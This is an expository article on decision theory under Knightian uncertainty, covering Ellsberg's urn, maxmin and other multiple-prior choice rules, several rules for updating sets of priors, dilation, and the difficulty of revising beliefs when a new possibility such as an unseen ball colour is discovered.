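# Knightian uncertainty and sets of priors: how beliefs should change when new possibilities are discovered

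## Knightian uncertainty and the set of priors

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which a person cannot justify assigning a numerical probability. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is one in six, and an insurer can use records to estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year. Nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the chance that a new kind of business will survive, or that a particular person will govern a country in thirty years. The term is named after the American economist Frank Knight, though much of the later literature calls it ambiguity. A common model represents a person's beliefs under such uncertainty with a set of probability measures, called the set of priors, instead of a single measure. A large body of theory covers how to make choices with such a set and how to revise it after learning that a foreseen event has happened. It offers much less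 guidance on how to revise the set when a person discovers a possibility they had never considered, and economists and philosophers disagree about how to fill that gap.

### Knight's distinction

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He argued that a loss a firm can measure in advance is just another cost. A champagne producer who knows what proportion of bottles burst can add the loss to the price, and insurance turns losses from fires into a known cost too. Knight used "risk" for hazards like these, where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with a die, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations so close to unique that nobody can assemble a group of similar cases.

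Oddly, Knight did not think the distinction mattered for a single bet. He imagined a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, and concluded that the man "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". He also briefly mentioned another source of uncertainty, "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. That remark comes close to the problem of unlisted possibilities, but the formal theory developed from the urn example.

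### Ellsberg's urn

If Knight was right about the wager, one could treat everybody's choices as though they were based on ordinary probabilities. The statistician L. J. Savage made this idea rigorous in 1954 by proving that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had one probability measure and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described choices that many sensible people make and that no single measure can explain.

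An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between bet I, which pays $100 if the ball is red, and bet II, which pays $100 if it is black. Then you choose between bet III, which pays $100 on red or yellow, and bet IV, which pays $100 on black or yellow. Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. You know that 30 of the 90 balls win under bet I and 60 win under bet IV, whereas the number that win under bets II and III depends on the unknown mix of black and yellow.

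Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours, and let $100 have a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0.

- Preferring I to II requires r > b.
- Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

No probabilities satisfy both conditions. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that a payoff two acts have in common should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow, and the two pairs are otherwise identical.

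Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He asked colleagues, let them think it over in the light of the axioms, and found that a number of them, including Savage, stuck to their choices. Others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), though it is far from universal and some studies suggest that it is rarer than people usually suppose. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a rival explanation, which is that people may suspect that whoever offers a bet on an unseen mix has rigged it. A suspicious person with precise probabilities could choose the same way. This is a fair worry about what the experiments show, but it bears less on whether someone who trusts the experimenter may reasonably refuse to act as if the 60 balls were half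 black and half yellow.

### States, events and the set

Ellsberg already had most of the modern model. The person at the urn knows enough to rule out every distribution in which the probability of red is not 1/3. That leaves the family (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) for red, black and yellow, with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the person may have no reason to favour one member over another. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for the quality of information that leaves a person with little confidence in any one estimate.

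The standard vocabulary goes as follows. A state space is the list of mutually exclusive possibilities over which a person's probabilities are defined, here red, black and yellow. An event is a set of states, such as "black or yellow". An act assigns an outcome to each state, so each of Ellsberg's bets is an act. A set of priors is the set of probability measures that the person treats as admissible; philosophers also call it a credal set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For Ellsberg's urn they come out like this:

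| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red or black | 1/3 | 1 |

The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. The probability of "red or yellow" can be as high as 1 because the probability of black can be as low as 0.

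These intervals carry less information than the set itself. Every prior in the set makes "red or black" more probable than "black", by exactly 1/3, but the intervals for the two events overlap and so don't show this ranking. In the model, as the philosopher Anna Mahtani explains it in *Imprecise Probabilities*, whatever holds across all the measures in the set holds for the person. The priors also all agree that red is half as probable as "black or yellow", but they disagree about the ratio of red to black, which runs from 1/2 upward without limit.

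The table is based on the assumption that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Not knowing how many balls are yellow is different from never having considered that a ball could be yellow.

### Maxmin expected utility

A set of priors does not yet tell anyone what to choose. The best-known rule comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper whose journal version followed in 1989. They supposed that a person with too little information to form one prior considers several, and, being averse to uncertainty, values each act at the lowest expected utility it has under any of them. For an act f, a utility function u and a set of priors C, the value is

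V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s (with infinitely many states it becomes an integral). The person prefers the act with the higher V.

For Ellsberg's bets, V is the lower probability of winning, which is 1/3 for bet I, 0 for bet II, 1/3 for bet III and 2/3 for bet IV. So bet I ranks above bet II and bet IV above bet III, which matches the usual choices. The contradiction disappears because the person uses different priors for different bets. Bet II has its lowest value when there are no black balls, and bet III when there are no yellow ones. This rule differs from comparing worst payoffs, which are $0 for all four bets. Ellsberg pointed out that anyone who looked only at worst payoffs would be indifferent within each pair.

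Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that a person's preferences fit the formula exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms, and that the closed and convex set C is then unique unless the person is indifferent among all acts. (Convex means that any average of two priors in the set is also in it.) Most of the axioms are ordinary, such as that any two acts can be compared and that an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. One addition is uncertainty aversion, which requires that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

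The other change is to the independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. In its standard form, a person who prefers f to g must still prefer f when both acts are mixed in the same proportion with any third act h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is constant, paying the same in every state, and they call the weaker condition certainty-independence. Their reason is that mixing with a non-constant act can hedge against uncertainty and so change the ranking, while mixing with a constant act cannot. In the urn example, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0. Suppose we mix each with a bet on yellow, tossing a fair coin to decide which of the two bets counts. The red-and-yellow mixture is worth only 1/6, since there may be no yellow balls. The black-and-yellow mixture is worth 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because the 60 balls that aren't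 red are all black or yellow, so the preference reverses. These mixtures are bets III and IV at half the stakes, so Ellsberg's choices violate full independence.

Under this rule, the full set of priors gives a ticket on black the same value as a ticket that cannot win, and few people are that pessimistic. If the set is narrowed so that the probability of black runs only from 1/6 to 1/2, the ticket has some value and the usual choices survive, with values of 1/3 against 1/6 and 2/3 against 1/2. But nothing in the description of the urn singles out 1/6 and 1/2, so these bounds need some other justification.

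### Rules that leave options incomparable

Under maxmin a person can rank any two acts. The economist Truman Bewley dropped this requirement but kept independence in *Knightian Decision Theory*, also from 1986. On his approach a person prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Red has the better odds if λ is below 1/3 and black if it is above, so bets I and II are not comparable, and neither are III and IV. The approach therefore permits Ellsberg's choices but does not require them. To say what the person does, Bewley added an assumption of inertia, that they stay with the status quo unless some alternative is better under every prior. Someone who holds a ticket on black will not swap it for one on red. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) points out that without such an assumption a person could make an inconsistent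 series of choices.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different test, which he named E-admissibility. An option passes if it is the best one available under at least one prior in the set. Red and black both pass. Levi then allowed further considerations, such as how secure each option is, to decide among the options that pass.

The rules can disagree even when applied to the same set of priors. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. There are two states, and the probability of the first lies between 0.25 and 0.75. One option gives 1 unit of utility in the first state, another gives 1 unit in the second, and a third gives 0.4 for certain. Maxmin selects the third option because the expected utility of each of the others could be as low as 0.25. Levi's test rejects only the third option,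 because under any prior one of the other two has an expected utility of at least 0.5. A rule like Bewley's, which discards an option only when a single alternative beats it under every prior, keeps all three.

### What the set stands for

We can picture the set as a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. For an actual group this picture is nearly literal, and it gives a reason not to average the members' opinions into one, which is that averaging can lose what they agree on. Suppose one member gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and they agree only that the events are independent. The average gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives both together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4.

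Others take the set to represent the limits of the evidence. For a coin known to be fair, the set contains only 1/2 as the probability of heads, while for a coin of unknown bias it runs from 0 to 1. James Joyce holds that people must be this imprecise when their evidence is, while other philosophers say only that they may be. A precise Bayesian would assign 1/2 to both coins and say that they differ in how easily a few tosses would change that probability. This represents the difference but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, gives no reason to prefer betting on the fair coin. Levi also insisted that the set does not stand in for one true probability hidden in the person's head. If it did, the two lines of algebra above would apply to that probability, and Ellsberg's choices would be irrational.

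Many economists treat the set only as a representation of preferences, meaning whatever collection of measures reproduces the person's choices under the chosen rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem establishes no more than this. On this reading, the range from 1/6 to 1/2 needs no further defence, even though the person might have no information about the balls and a relaxed attitude to ambiguity. Nehring (2016) doubts that one can infer anything behind the behaviour from purely behavioural data by formal inference alone.

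If the set of priors marks the limits of the evidence, there can be a right answer about whether it should become wider or narrower when a new possibility is discovered. If it only summarises a person's preferences, we have to wait and see what they choose.

### The objection that one must choose anyway

The precise Bayesian's main objection is that this indecision disappears when a person has to choose. A person offered two tickets will take one, and an observer can interpret the choice as a preference, or at least as indifference. On this view, "I cannot compare them" does not describe anything people do. If preferences are complete and satisfy Savage's other axioms, they imply a single probability measure.

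The usual reply appeals to small improvements. If you are indifferent between a ticket on red and a ticket on black, adding one dollar to the red prize should make you prefer red, but it need not if you cannot compare the two. The sweetened red ticket is still worse than black whenever λ is well above 1/3, so under Bewley's rule a person who holds the black ticket keeps it. Incomparability and indifference therefore lead to different behaviour, and the distinction is not just verbal.

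That reply seems right but incomplete. It does not say how to choose well when the priors disagree, and inertia makes the answer depend on which ticket the person already held. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, accept that the person must eventually decide, and they apply both rules to the same set of priors. Bewley's unanimity rule gives the preferences that the person could defend to anyone else. Maxmin gives a complete ranking, including choices that the person cannot prove right but that nobody could convince them are wrong. Because this ranking is complete, the precise Bayesian can no longer object that it leaves the person undecided, and has to defend the sure-thing principle instead.

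## Updating a set of priors on an event already foreseen

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and, before showing it to you, tells you that it is not yellow. You had already foreseen this possibility, since "not yellow" means "red or black" and both colours were on your list. With a single probability measure, you would apply Bayes' rule, which sets the new probability of an event A to P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), where E is the event you learned. There are several ways to update a set of priors, and they differ even on whether you should now bet on red or black.

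### The two standard rules

The generalised Bayes rule applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. Economists usually call it full Bayesian or prior-by-prior updating. If C is the set of priors, the new set is

C(E) = { P(· | E) : P in C and P(E) > 0 }.

The condition P(E) > 0 drops any prior that gave the event E zero probability. Each prior must already have assigned E a probability, so the formula cannot be applied if E was never among the events considered.

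In Ellsberg's urn, a prior gives red a probability of 1/3, black λ and yellow 2/3 − λ, and so "not yellow" 1/3 + λ. Once we learn that the ball drawn is not yellow, the probability of red becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + λ), which is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has 60. The probability of red was exactly 1/3 and now ranges from 1/3 to 1, while the probability of black still ranges from 0 to 2/3.

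Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in a paper of 1993, also uses the news to judge the priors. It keeps only those that gave the event the highest probability and conditions them:

C(E) = { P(· | E) : P in C and P(E) = max over Q in C of Q(E) }.

The probability 1/3 + λ is highest when λ is 2/3, so only the prior with 60 black balls remains. This removes the ambiguity, since red now has probability exactly 1/3 and black has probability 2/3.

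Kovach (2023), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, uses an example to show a drawback of both the generalised Bayes rule and maximum likelihood updating. An investor asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay flat or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth. The experts had given this event probabilities of 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12. Under the generalised Bayes rule, she takes the first expert as seriously as before, despite the poor forecast. Under maximum likelihood, she listens only to the third, although the second did almost as well.

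If a Bayesian starts out treating black and yellow alike, learning that the drawn ball isn't yellow leaves red and black equally likely. Each had a probability of 1/3, the news rules out neither, and so each now has 1/2. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, gives a reason one might want to bet on black over red. The news suggests that the urn holds more black balls than yellow ones, and so probably more than 30 black balls. The Bayesian also concludes that black balls probably outnumber yellow ones, but this matters for bets on a second draw, not on the ball already drawn. The intuition may still move some people. Suleymanov cites an experiment in which about one in five people who were neutral towards ambiguity changed their ranking of bets in a way that Bayes' rule forbids.

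### Plans that do not survive the news

Dynamic consistency is the requirement that a plan you judge best beforehand still be best after the information arrives. To test it, suppose you will hear whether the ball is yellow before you have to choose within each of Ellsberg's pairs. If it is yellow the choice makes no difference, because the two bets in a pair pay the same on yellow. So you can plan now what to choose if it is not. These are the maxmin values of the four bets, with the full set of priors:

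| Bet | Before the news | After "not yellow", generalised Bayes | After "not yellow", maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II: black | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| III: red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| IV: black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Before the news, you prefer a bet on "black or yellow", worth 2/3, to a bet on "red or yellow", worth 1/3. Once you learn that the ball is not yellow, a bet on red is worth 1/3 under the generalised Bayes rule and a bet on black is worth nothing, so you abandon your original choice. Under maximum likelihood updating, you keep that choice but abandon your plan to bet on red rather than black in the first pair, because black is now worth twice as much as red.

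A better formula for the new set would not solve this problem. Once yellow is ruled out, bets I and III both pay only on red, and bets II and IV both pay only on black. Anyone who considers only the remaining possibilities, an assumption economists call consequentialism, must then rank I against II the same way as III against IV, but Ellsberg's choices rank them in opposite ways. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, point out that this problem affects every theory in which people reason backward from their last choice. A person can't satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency while holding Ellsberg's strict preferences.

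Although people do change their minds, this inconsistency is a problem because you can foresee it. In the second pair, you know that if you hear the news you will switch to the red ticket, which turns a plan worth 2/3 into one worth 1/3. You would therefore pay not to hear it. A Bayesian with one prior never has a reason to refuse free information that bears only on their own choice. Hill (2020) argues that the conflict arises only because the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly. Most of the literature accepts the conflict and looks for something to give up.

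### Enlarging the set

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both consistency and consequentialism by restricting which sets of priors a person may hold. Any prior for the urn splits into the probability q of the first piece of news, "not yellow", and the probability r of red given that news. In Ellsberg's set, q and r each run from 1/3 to 1, but their product is the probability of red, which must equal 1/3, so a high q always comes with a low r.

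A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of an admissible q with an admissible r. Epstein and Schneider proved that if a person's preferences have the maxmin form at every stage and meet some regularity conditions, they are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the person updates it by the generalised Bayes rule. Any set that is not rectangular is contained in a smallest rectangular set. In the smallest rectangular set for the urn, the prior probability of red, q × r, can be anywhere from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1.

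This restores consistency. Since the larger set allows red a probability of 1, "black or yellow" is now worth 0 beforehand, while "red or yellow" is still worth 1/3. You plan to take red in both pairs, and you stick to that plan. But you no longer prefer the bet known to have 60 winning balls, and the set of priors was meant to explain that preference. You also have to act as if the probability of red might be 1/9, even though you know that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

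Starting from a narrower set doesn't avoid the problem. Epstein and Schneider consider a case where the ambiguous colour you bet on has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. The enlarged set then gives red a probability between 1/5 and 5/9, and "red or yellow" again ranks above "black or yellow", because its lowest probability is 1/2 rather than 4/9. They accept that this ranking is wrong for the urn and conclude that dynamic consistency is "problematic in some settings".

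They think the urn is a special case, though. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by one each period, and you will say only that the chance of an upward step is between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever happened earlier. You have described your beliefs one step at a time, with no ties between the steps, so the set built from them is automatically rectangular. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which you learn things. If you first learned whether the ball is red, Ellsberg's original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed and every split of the remaining probability is allowed.

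Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the probability laws that a person thinks possible from the set of priors that represents their preferences, and only the second has to be rectangular. This is a fair answer if the set only summarises choices. But if it is supposed to contain only the probabilities that the evidence allows, the enlarged set is wrong, because nothing you learned about the urn makes 1/9 a possible probability of red.

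### Letting the plan decide which priors count

Hanany and Klibanoff drop consequentialism instead. In their approach, which priors you update depends on what you planned to do. In the simplest version, you keep only the priors that support your plan, given that the event has happened.

For the first pair the plan was to bet on red, so you keep the priors that make red at least as probable as black, which are those with λ at most 1/3. Conditioning them on the news gives red a probability between 1/2 and 1, and you still prefer red. For the second pair the plan was "black or yellow", so you keep the priors with λ at least 1/3. Red then has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, and you still prefer black. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that a rule that preserves the original plan in this way always exists, for every maxmin preference and every event that has positive probability under all the priors.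 They also identified the rule that discards as few priors as possible, which for the urn is the one used here.

Adopting a single prior after the news that gives red and black 1/2 each does not always avoid the dependence on the plan. You would be indifferent in both original pairs and have no reason to depart from either plan, but this no longer holds when Hanany and Klibanoff add a hedge to each pair. The hedge pays $60 whether the ball is red or black, and pays the same on yellow as the other two bets. With Ellsberg's full set, nobody would choose it beforehand, since it is worth 0.2 in the first pair and 0.6 in the second, against 1/3 and 2/3 for the best bets. After the news it is worth a certain 0.6. No set of priors can then preserve both plans, because staying with red in the first pair requires every remaining prior to give red at least 0.6, and staying with black in the second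 requires every one to give black at least 0.6.

Two people who start with the same set of priors and hear the same news can end up with sets that do not overlap, only because they were considering different bets. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this because they think updated preferences should respect earlier choices, but it is harder to accept as an account of what someone should believe about a ball.

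Their version of consistency is also deliberately weak. It requires only that the plan you chose remain optimal, not that you keep your ranking of the plans you rejected. They proved that no rule that produces an ordinary set of priors can meet the stronger requirement of preserving your whole ranking of feasible plans.

### Carrying along what you would have won

Conditioning discards how probable each prior had made the event E, because it divides by P(E), and it also discards the payoffs outside E. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework developed by Vanessa Kosoy with Alex Appel, keeps both. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for cases where the true environment may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider. But its update rule makes a difference even in a simple urn problem.

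In this framework each member of the set is a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure that need not add up to 1, and b is a number, a stock of utility already counted. The value of an act f is

V(f) = min over (m, b) of [ Σ m(s) · u(f(s)) + b ].

An ordinary prior P is the pair (m, b) with m = P and b = 0. When you learn E, you restrict m to the states in E without rescaling it, and you add to b the expected utility your plan would have yielded outside E.

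In the second pair, yellow would have paid 1, so after "not yellow" the prior with parameter λ becomes a weight of 1/3 on red and λ on black, with b = 2/3 − λ. The red ticket is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 − λ, which can fall to 1/3, and the black ticket is worth λ + 2/3 − λ = 2/3 for every λ. In the first pair, yellow would have paid nothing, so b stays at 0, red is worth 1/3 and black can fall to 0. These values are the same as before the news, so the plans survive.

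The last step rescales the values so that a certain win is worth 1 and a certain loss is worth 0, without changing the ranking. In the first pair, this makes red worth 1 and black worth 0. In the second pair, the values stay at 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, the same as under maximum likelihood. For this urn, then, maximum likelihood gives the same values as always assuming that the excluded event would have paid the best possible prize.

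Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, this one preserves the entire ranking of plans that agree outside E. It can do so because the result of the update is generally no longer a set of probability measures. But you must still remember what you stood to win on yellow after you know that the ball isn't yellow, so this rule also violates consequentialism.

### When ignoring the news is the best plan

A more radical option is not to update at all. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, show that this can be the right policy for someone who wants to minimize their largest expected loss. This minimax criterion is equivalent to maxmin expected utility, with losses treated as negative utilities.

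In their example, you have to predict whether Y is 0 or 1, and you lose 1 if you are wrong. You know that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, you will see another quantity X, also 0 or 1, but you know nothing about how it relates to Y. The best plan made in advance is to predict 1 whatever X is, for an expected loss of 1/3. If you then see that X = 0 and condition every prior on it, some priors make Y = 1 certain and others make Y = 0 certain, so the probability of Y = 1 now ranges from 0 to 1. The cautious choice is then to toss a fair coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. The same thing happens if you see that X = 1, so you would do better not to look at X.

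Their general result is that some best plan ignores X if, for every probability distribution for Y that the set allows, the set also contains a prior with that same distribution for Y under which X and Y are independent. Then X tells us nothing about Y in the worst case, so a plan that relies on X gains nothing there and may lose in other cases.

Sometimes neither ignoring new information nor conditioning on it is best. In the Monty Hall problem, you choose one of three doors, a host who knows where the car is opens another door to show a goat, and you may then switch. The priors agree that the car was equally likely to be behind each door but disagree about which door the host opens when he has a choice. Grünwald and Halpern add a small penalty ε for switching. The best plan made in advance is still to switch every time. Someone who ignores which door the host opened will stay put, since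 all the doors seem equally good and switching carries a penalty while staying has none. Someone who conditions every prior will switch with probability 1/(2 + ε), a little less than half the time.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining a bookie who picks the prior that will hurt you most. If the bookie must pick before anyone sees X, the plan you made in advance is right both before and after you see X. If the bookie may pick after seeing X, you should condition. When the set is rectangular, conditioning is optimal in both games. On this account, the conflict comes from confusing the two games, not from inconsistency. Ellsberg's urn looks much more like the first game, because somebody put the balls in before the draw and can't change them afterwards. That is a reason to stay with the original plan and to distrust the generalised Bayes rule as a guide to choice, even if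 it correctly describes what you know. Making the set rectangular would be a poor remedy in the prediction example, because the smallest rectangular set containing the original set includes every possible distribution and so loses the one thing you knew, that Y is 1 with probability 2/3.

### Dilation

In the prediction example, every possible observation widens an interval. Statisticians call this dilation, and its best-known case involves a fair coin. Let H be the event that the coin lands heads, and let A be an event you know nothing about, so its probability a could be anything from 0 to 1. The coin has no connection with A, so every prior treats H and A as independent. You then learn that H occurs if and only if A does.

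Under a prior that gives A probability a, H and A are both true with probability a/2 and both false with probability (1 − a)/2. "H if and only if A" then has probability 1/2, and the probability of H given that news is (a/2) / (1/2) = a. Since a could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If you learn instead that H and A do not match, the probability of heads becomes 1 − a, which covers the same interval. Maximum likelihood does not narrow the interval, because every prior gave the news the same probability of 1/2 and so none is ruled out.

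The philosopher Roger White illustrated this with a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone writes whichever is true, A or not-A, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, paints over the heads and tails markings, and tosses it. You see it land with "A" facing up. White finds it absurd that this should undermine your confidence that the chance of heads is 1/2, since you have no idea whether A is true. He also thinks you should respect the opinions you know you are going to have, so if you are certain that your probability for heads will run from 0 to 1 once you see the coin, it should already do so before the toss.

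Part of the answer is that the news is relevant, even though it looks irrelevant. If you were sure of A, seeing "A" face up would prove that the coin had landed heads, and if you were sure that A was false, it would prove tails. It has no bearing on heads only if a is exactly 1/2, which you were not willing to say. On White's second point, the two possible outcomes leave you with the same interval for heads but with different sets of priors. After one outcome, heads is true exactly when A is true, and after the other, exactly when A is false. Within each single prior, the probability of heads also equals its expected value after the update, since the average of a and 1 − a is 1/2.

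These replies make dilation defensible as a description of the evidence, but they don't help a person who has to bet. A maxmin chooser values a ticket on heads at 1/2 before the news and at 0 afterwards, whichever side faces up. Grünwald and Halpern's condition applies here because every prior gives heads probability 1/2, and under the prior with a = 1/2, heads is independent of the news. So one of the best plans a person can make in advance for betting on heads is to ignore which side faces up.

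### Sets too wide to learn

A set of priors is vacuous about an event if it allows the event any probability from 0 to 1. Under the generalised Bayes rule, such a set may remain vacuous however much evidence is observed, even though it seems the honest way to represent complete ignorance.

Suppose an urn holds either nine black balls and one white, or one black and nine white, and you have no idea which. Let x be the prior probability that the urn is the mostly black one. Someone draws a black ball and puts it back. The new probability is

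0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)).

This posterior probability is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, and it takes every value in between as x varies. So although each prior between 0 and 1 updates as it should, the set still covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. Excluding the two dogmatic priors at the ends makes no real difference, because the set still contains priors arbitrarily close to them. After ten black balls in a row, a prior that gave the mostly black urn about one chance in 3.5 billion has only just reached 1/2, and priors that gave it a smaller chance are still below 1/2.

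This did not trouble the statistician Peter Walley, who regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state and recommended priors that are only close to vacuous. If x runs from 0.01 to 0.99, three black balls in a row move the interval to between 0.88 and almost 1. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that a vacuous set is ever a legitimate state of belief. Both answers solve the problem, but someone must then justify starting the interval at 0.01 rather than 0.0001, and the speed of learning depends on that choice. A person who adopted a set of priors to avoid inventing numbers may object to having to choose one here.

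Maximum likelihood fails in the opposite direction. After one black ball, it keeps only the prior that gave black the highest probability, x = 1, so you become certain that the urn is the mostly black one. If you apply the rule draw by draw, no number of later white balls will change your mind.

### Rules between the two extremes

Kovach's partial Bayesian updating is a compromise. You choose a threshold ρ between 0 and 1, keep every prior that gave the event at least ρ times the highest probability that any prior gave it, and condition those:

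C(E) = { P(· | E) : P in C and P(E) ≥ ρ · max over Q in C of Q(E) }.

A threshold of 0 gives the generalised Bayes rule and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood. Kovach lets the threshold ρ differ from event to event and characterises the rule by axioms on preferences. With a threshold of 0.8, the investor with three experts drops the first and keeps the other two. Someone who starts with a vacuous set about the black and white urn can still learn if the threshold is 1/2, since seeing one black ball moves them to an interval from 7/8 to 1.

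Under the compromise, people still don't keep to both of Ellsberg's plans. After "not yellow", a person with a threshold below 1/2 prefers red, which breaks the plan for the second pair, while one with a threshold above 1/2 prefers black, which breaks the plan for the first. At exactly 1/2 they are indifferent between red and black, and the $60 hedge tempts them away from both plans. Kovach also shows that the order of the news can affect the result, because later evidence can't bring back a prior that has already been discarded. Of the rules in this family, only the generalised Bayes rule is guaranteed to give the same result in any order.

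Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes a different compromise, in which people keep the conditional beliefs they are more confident in and give up the rest. This rule includes both standard rules as special cases, and Hill designed it to avoid their trouble with complete ignorance. Suleymanov's robust maximum likelihood, another compromise, gives a person one best guess surrounded by a set of plausible priors. When news arrives, the person finds the plausible priors that gave the news the highest probability, picks the one closest to the original best guess, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

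Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating*, uses two urns of three balls to show a further oddity of rules that select priors by how well they predicted. Each urn holds one black ball, one white ball and a third that is black or white. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the risky urn, and nobody knows how it was decided in the ambiguous urn. Suppose a maxmin chooser's set of priors for the ambiguous urn includes every probability that the third ball is black. The chooser values a ticket that pays 1 if a black ball is drawn at 1/2 for the risky urn and 1/3 for the ambiguous one. Someone then draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back.

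For the risky urn, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the third ball is black from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes the ticket worth 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, Heyen uses a threshold of 4/5. The surviving priors, once updated, give a black third ball a probability between 3/4 and 1, so the ticket is worth at least 7/12. The person who disliked ambiguity now prefers the ambiguous urn, although the evidence from the two urns was identical. The threshold eliminated the even-odds prior, which is correct for the risky urn, because that prior gave the black ball a probability of 1/2 while another gave it 2/3. The generalised Bayes rule avoids this reversal, but it leaves the ambiguous ticket's value at 1/3 however many black balls are drawn.

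## Why conditioning cannot add a new event

Ellsberg's urn comes with a complete list of colours. Suppose instead you believe an urn holds only red and blue balls. You don't know the exact mix, but you have grounds to put the probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives blue the same range. Then you read in the maker's catalogue that some of these urns also contain green balls, though nobody has drawn one yet. How should your set of priors change?

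Conditioning cannot add green to your beliefs. Bayes' rule divides by the prior probability of what you learned, but your priors assign probabilities only to red, blue, "red or blue", and the impossible event. They assign none to green, so there is nothing to divide by. Conditioning on one of the old events doesn't help either, because it only sets the probabilities of some old states to zero and rescales the others.

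Using a set of priors does not solve this problem. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) describes the two standard updating rules, both of which end by conditioning priors that were already in the set. If none of those priors assigns a probability to green, selecting among them will not produce one that does. Karni and Vierø (2010) observe in *Reverse Bayesianism* that the universe of possibilities can only shrink under Bayesian updating, although in real life it also grows.

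Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, separate becoming aware of something from learning that it is true. Conditioning handles learning, but they think it "far from clear" how beliefs should change when only awareness changes. In their example, a mathematician hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time, learns nothing else, and still changes his methods of proof. Likewise, you become aware of green from the catalogue without learning that any ball is green.

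Conditioning can fail even when you have listed every outcome. In an example from *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025), you believe that a die is fair and then learn that it is biased, with an average roll of 5. "The average is 5" isn't a set of faces, so you need a larger space before you can condition on it.

A missing state can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose one ticket pays $10 whatever the colour, and another pays $9 on red or blue and $100 on green. On the two-colour list, the first ticket is better in every state, so choosing the second looks like a mistake. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) makes the general point that classical decision theory treats every listed state as possible and every other state as impossible, so a list that is too short makes some acts look dominated when they are not.

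### Unawareness and probability zero

According to Schipper (2025), *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, a person who is unaware of an event assigns it no probability, "not even zero probability". So before you read the catalogue, you did not give green a probability of 0. If you had, you would have been certain that the ball would not be green, and willing to bet everything you owned on that. But you had never thought of green, so you had no opinion about "not green" either.

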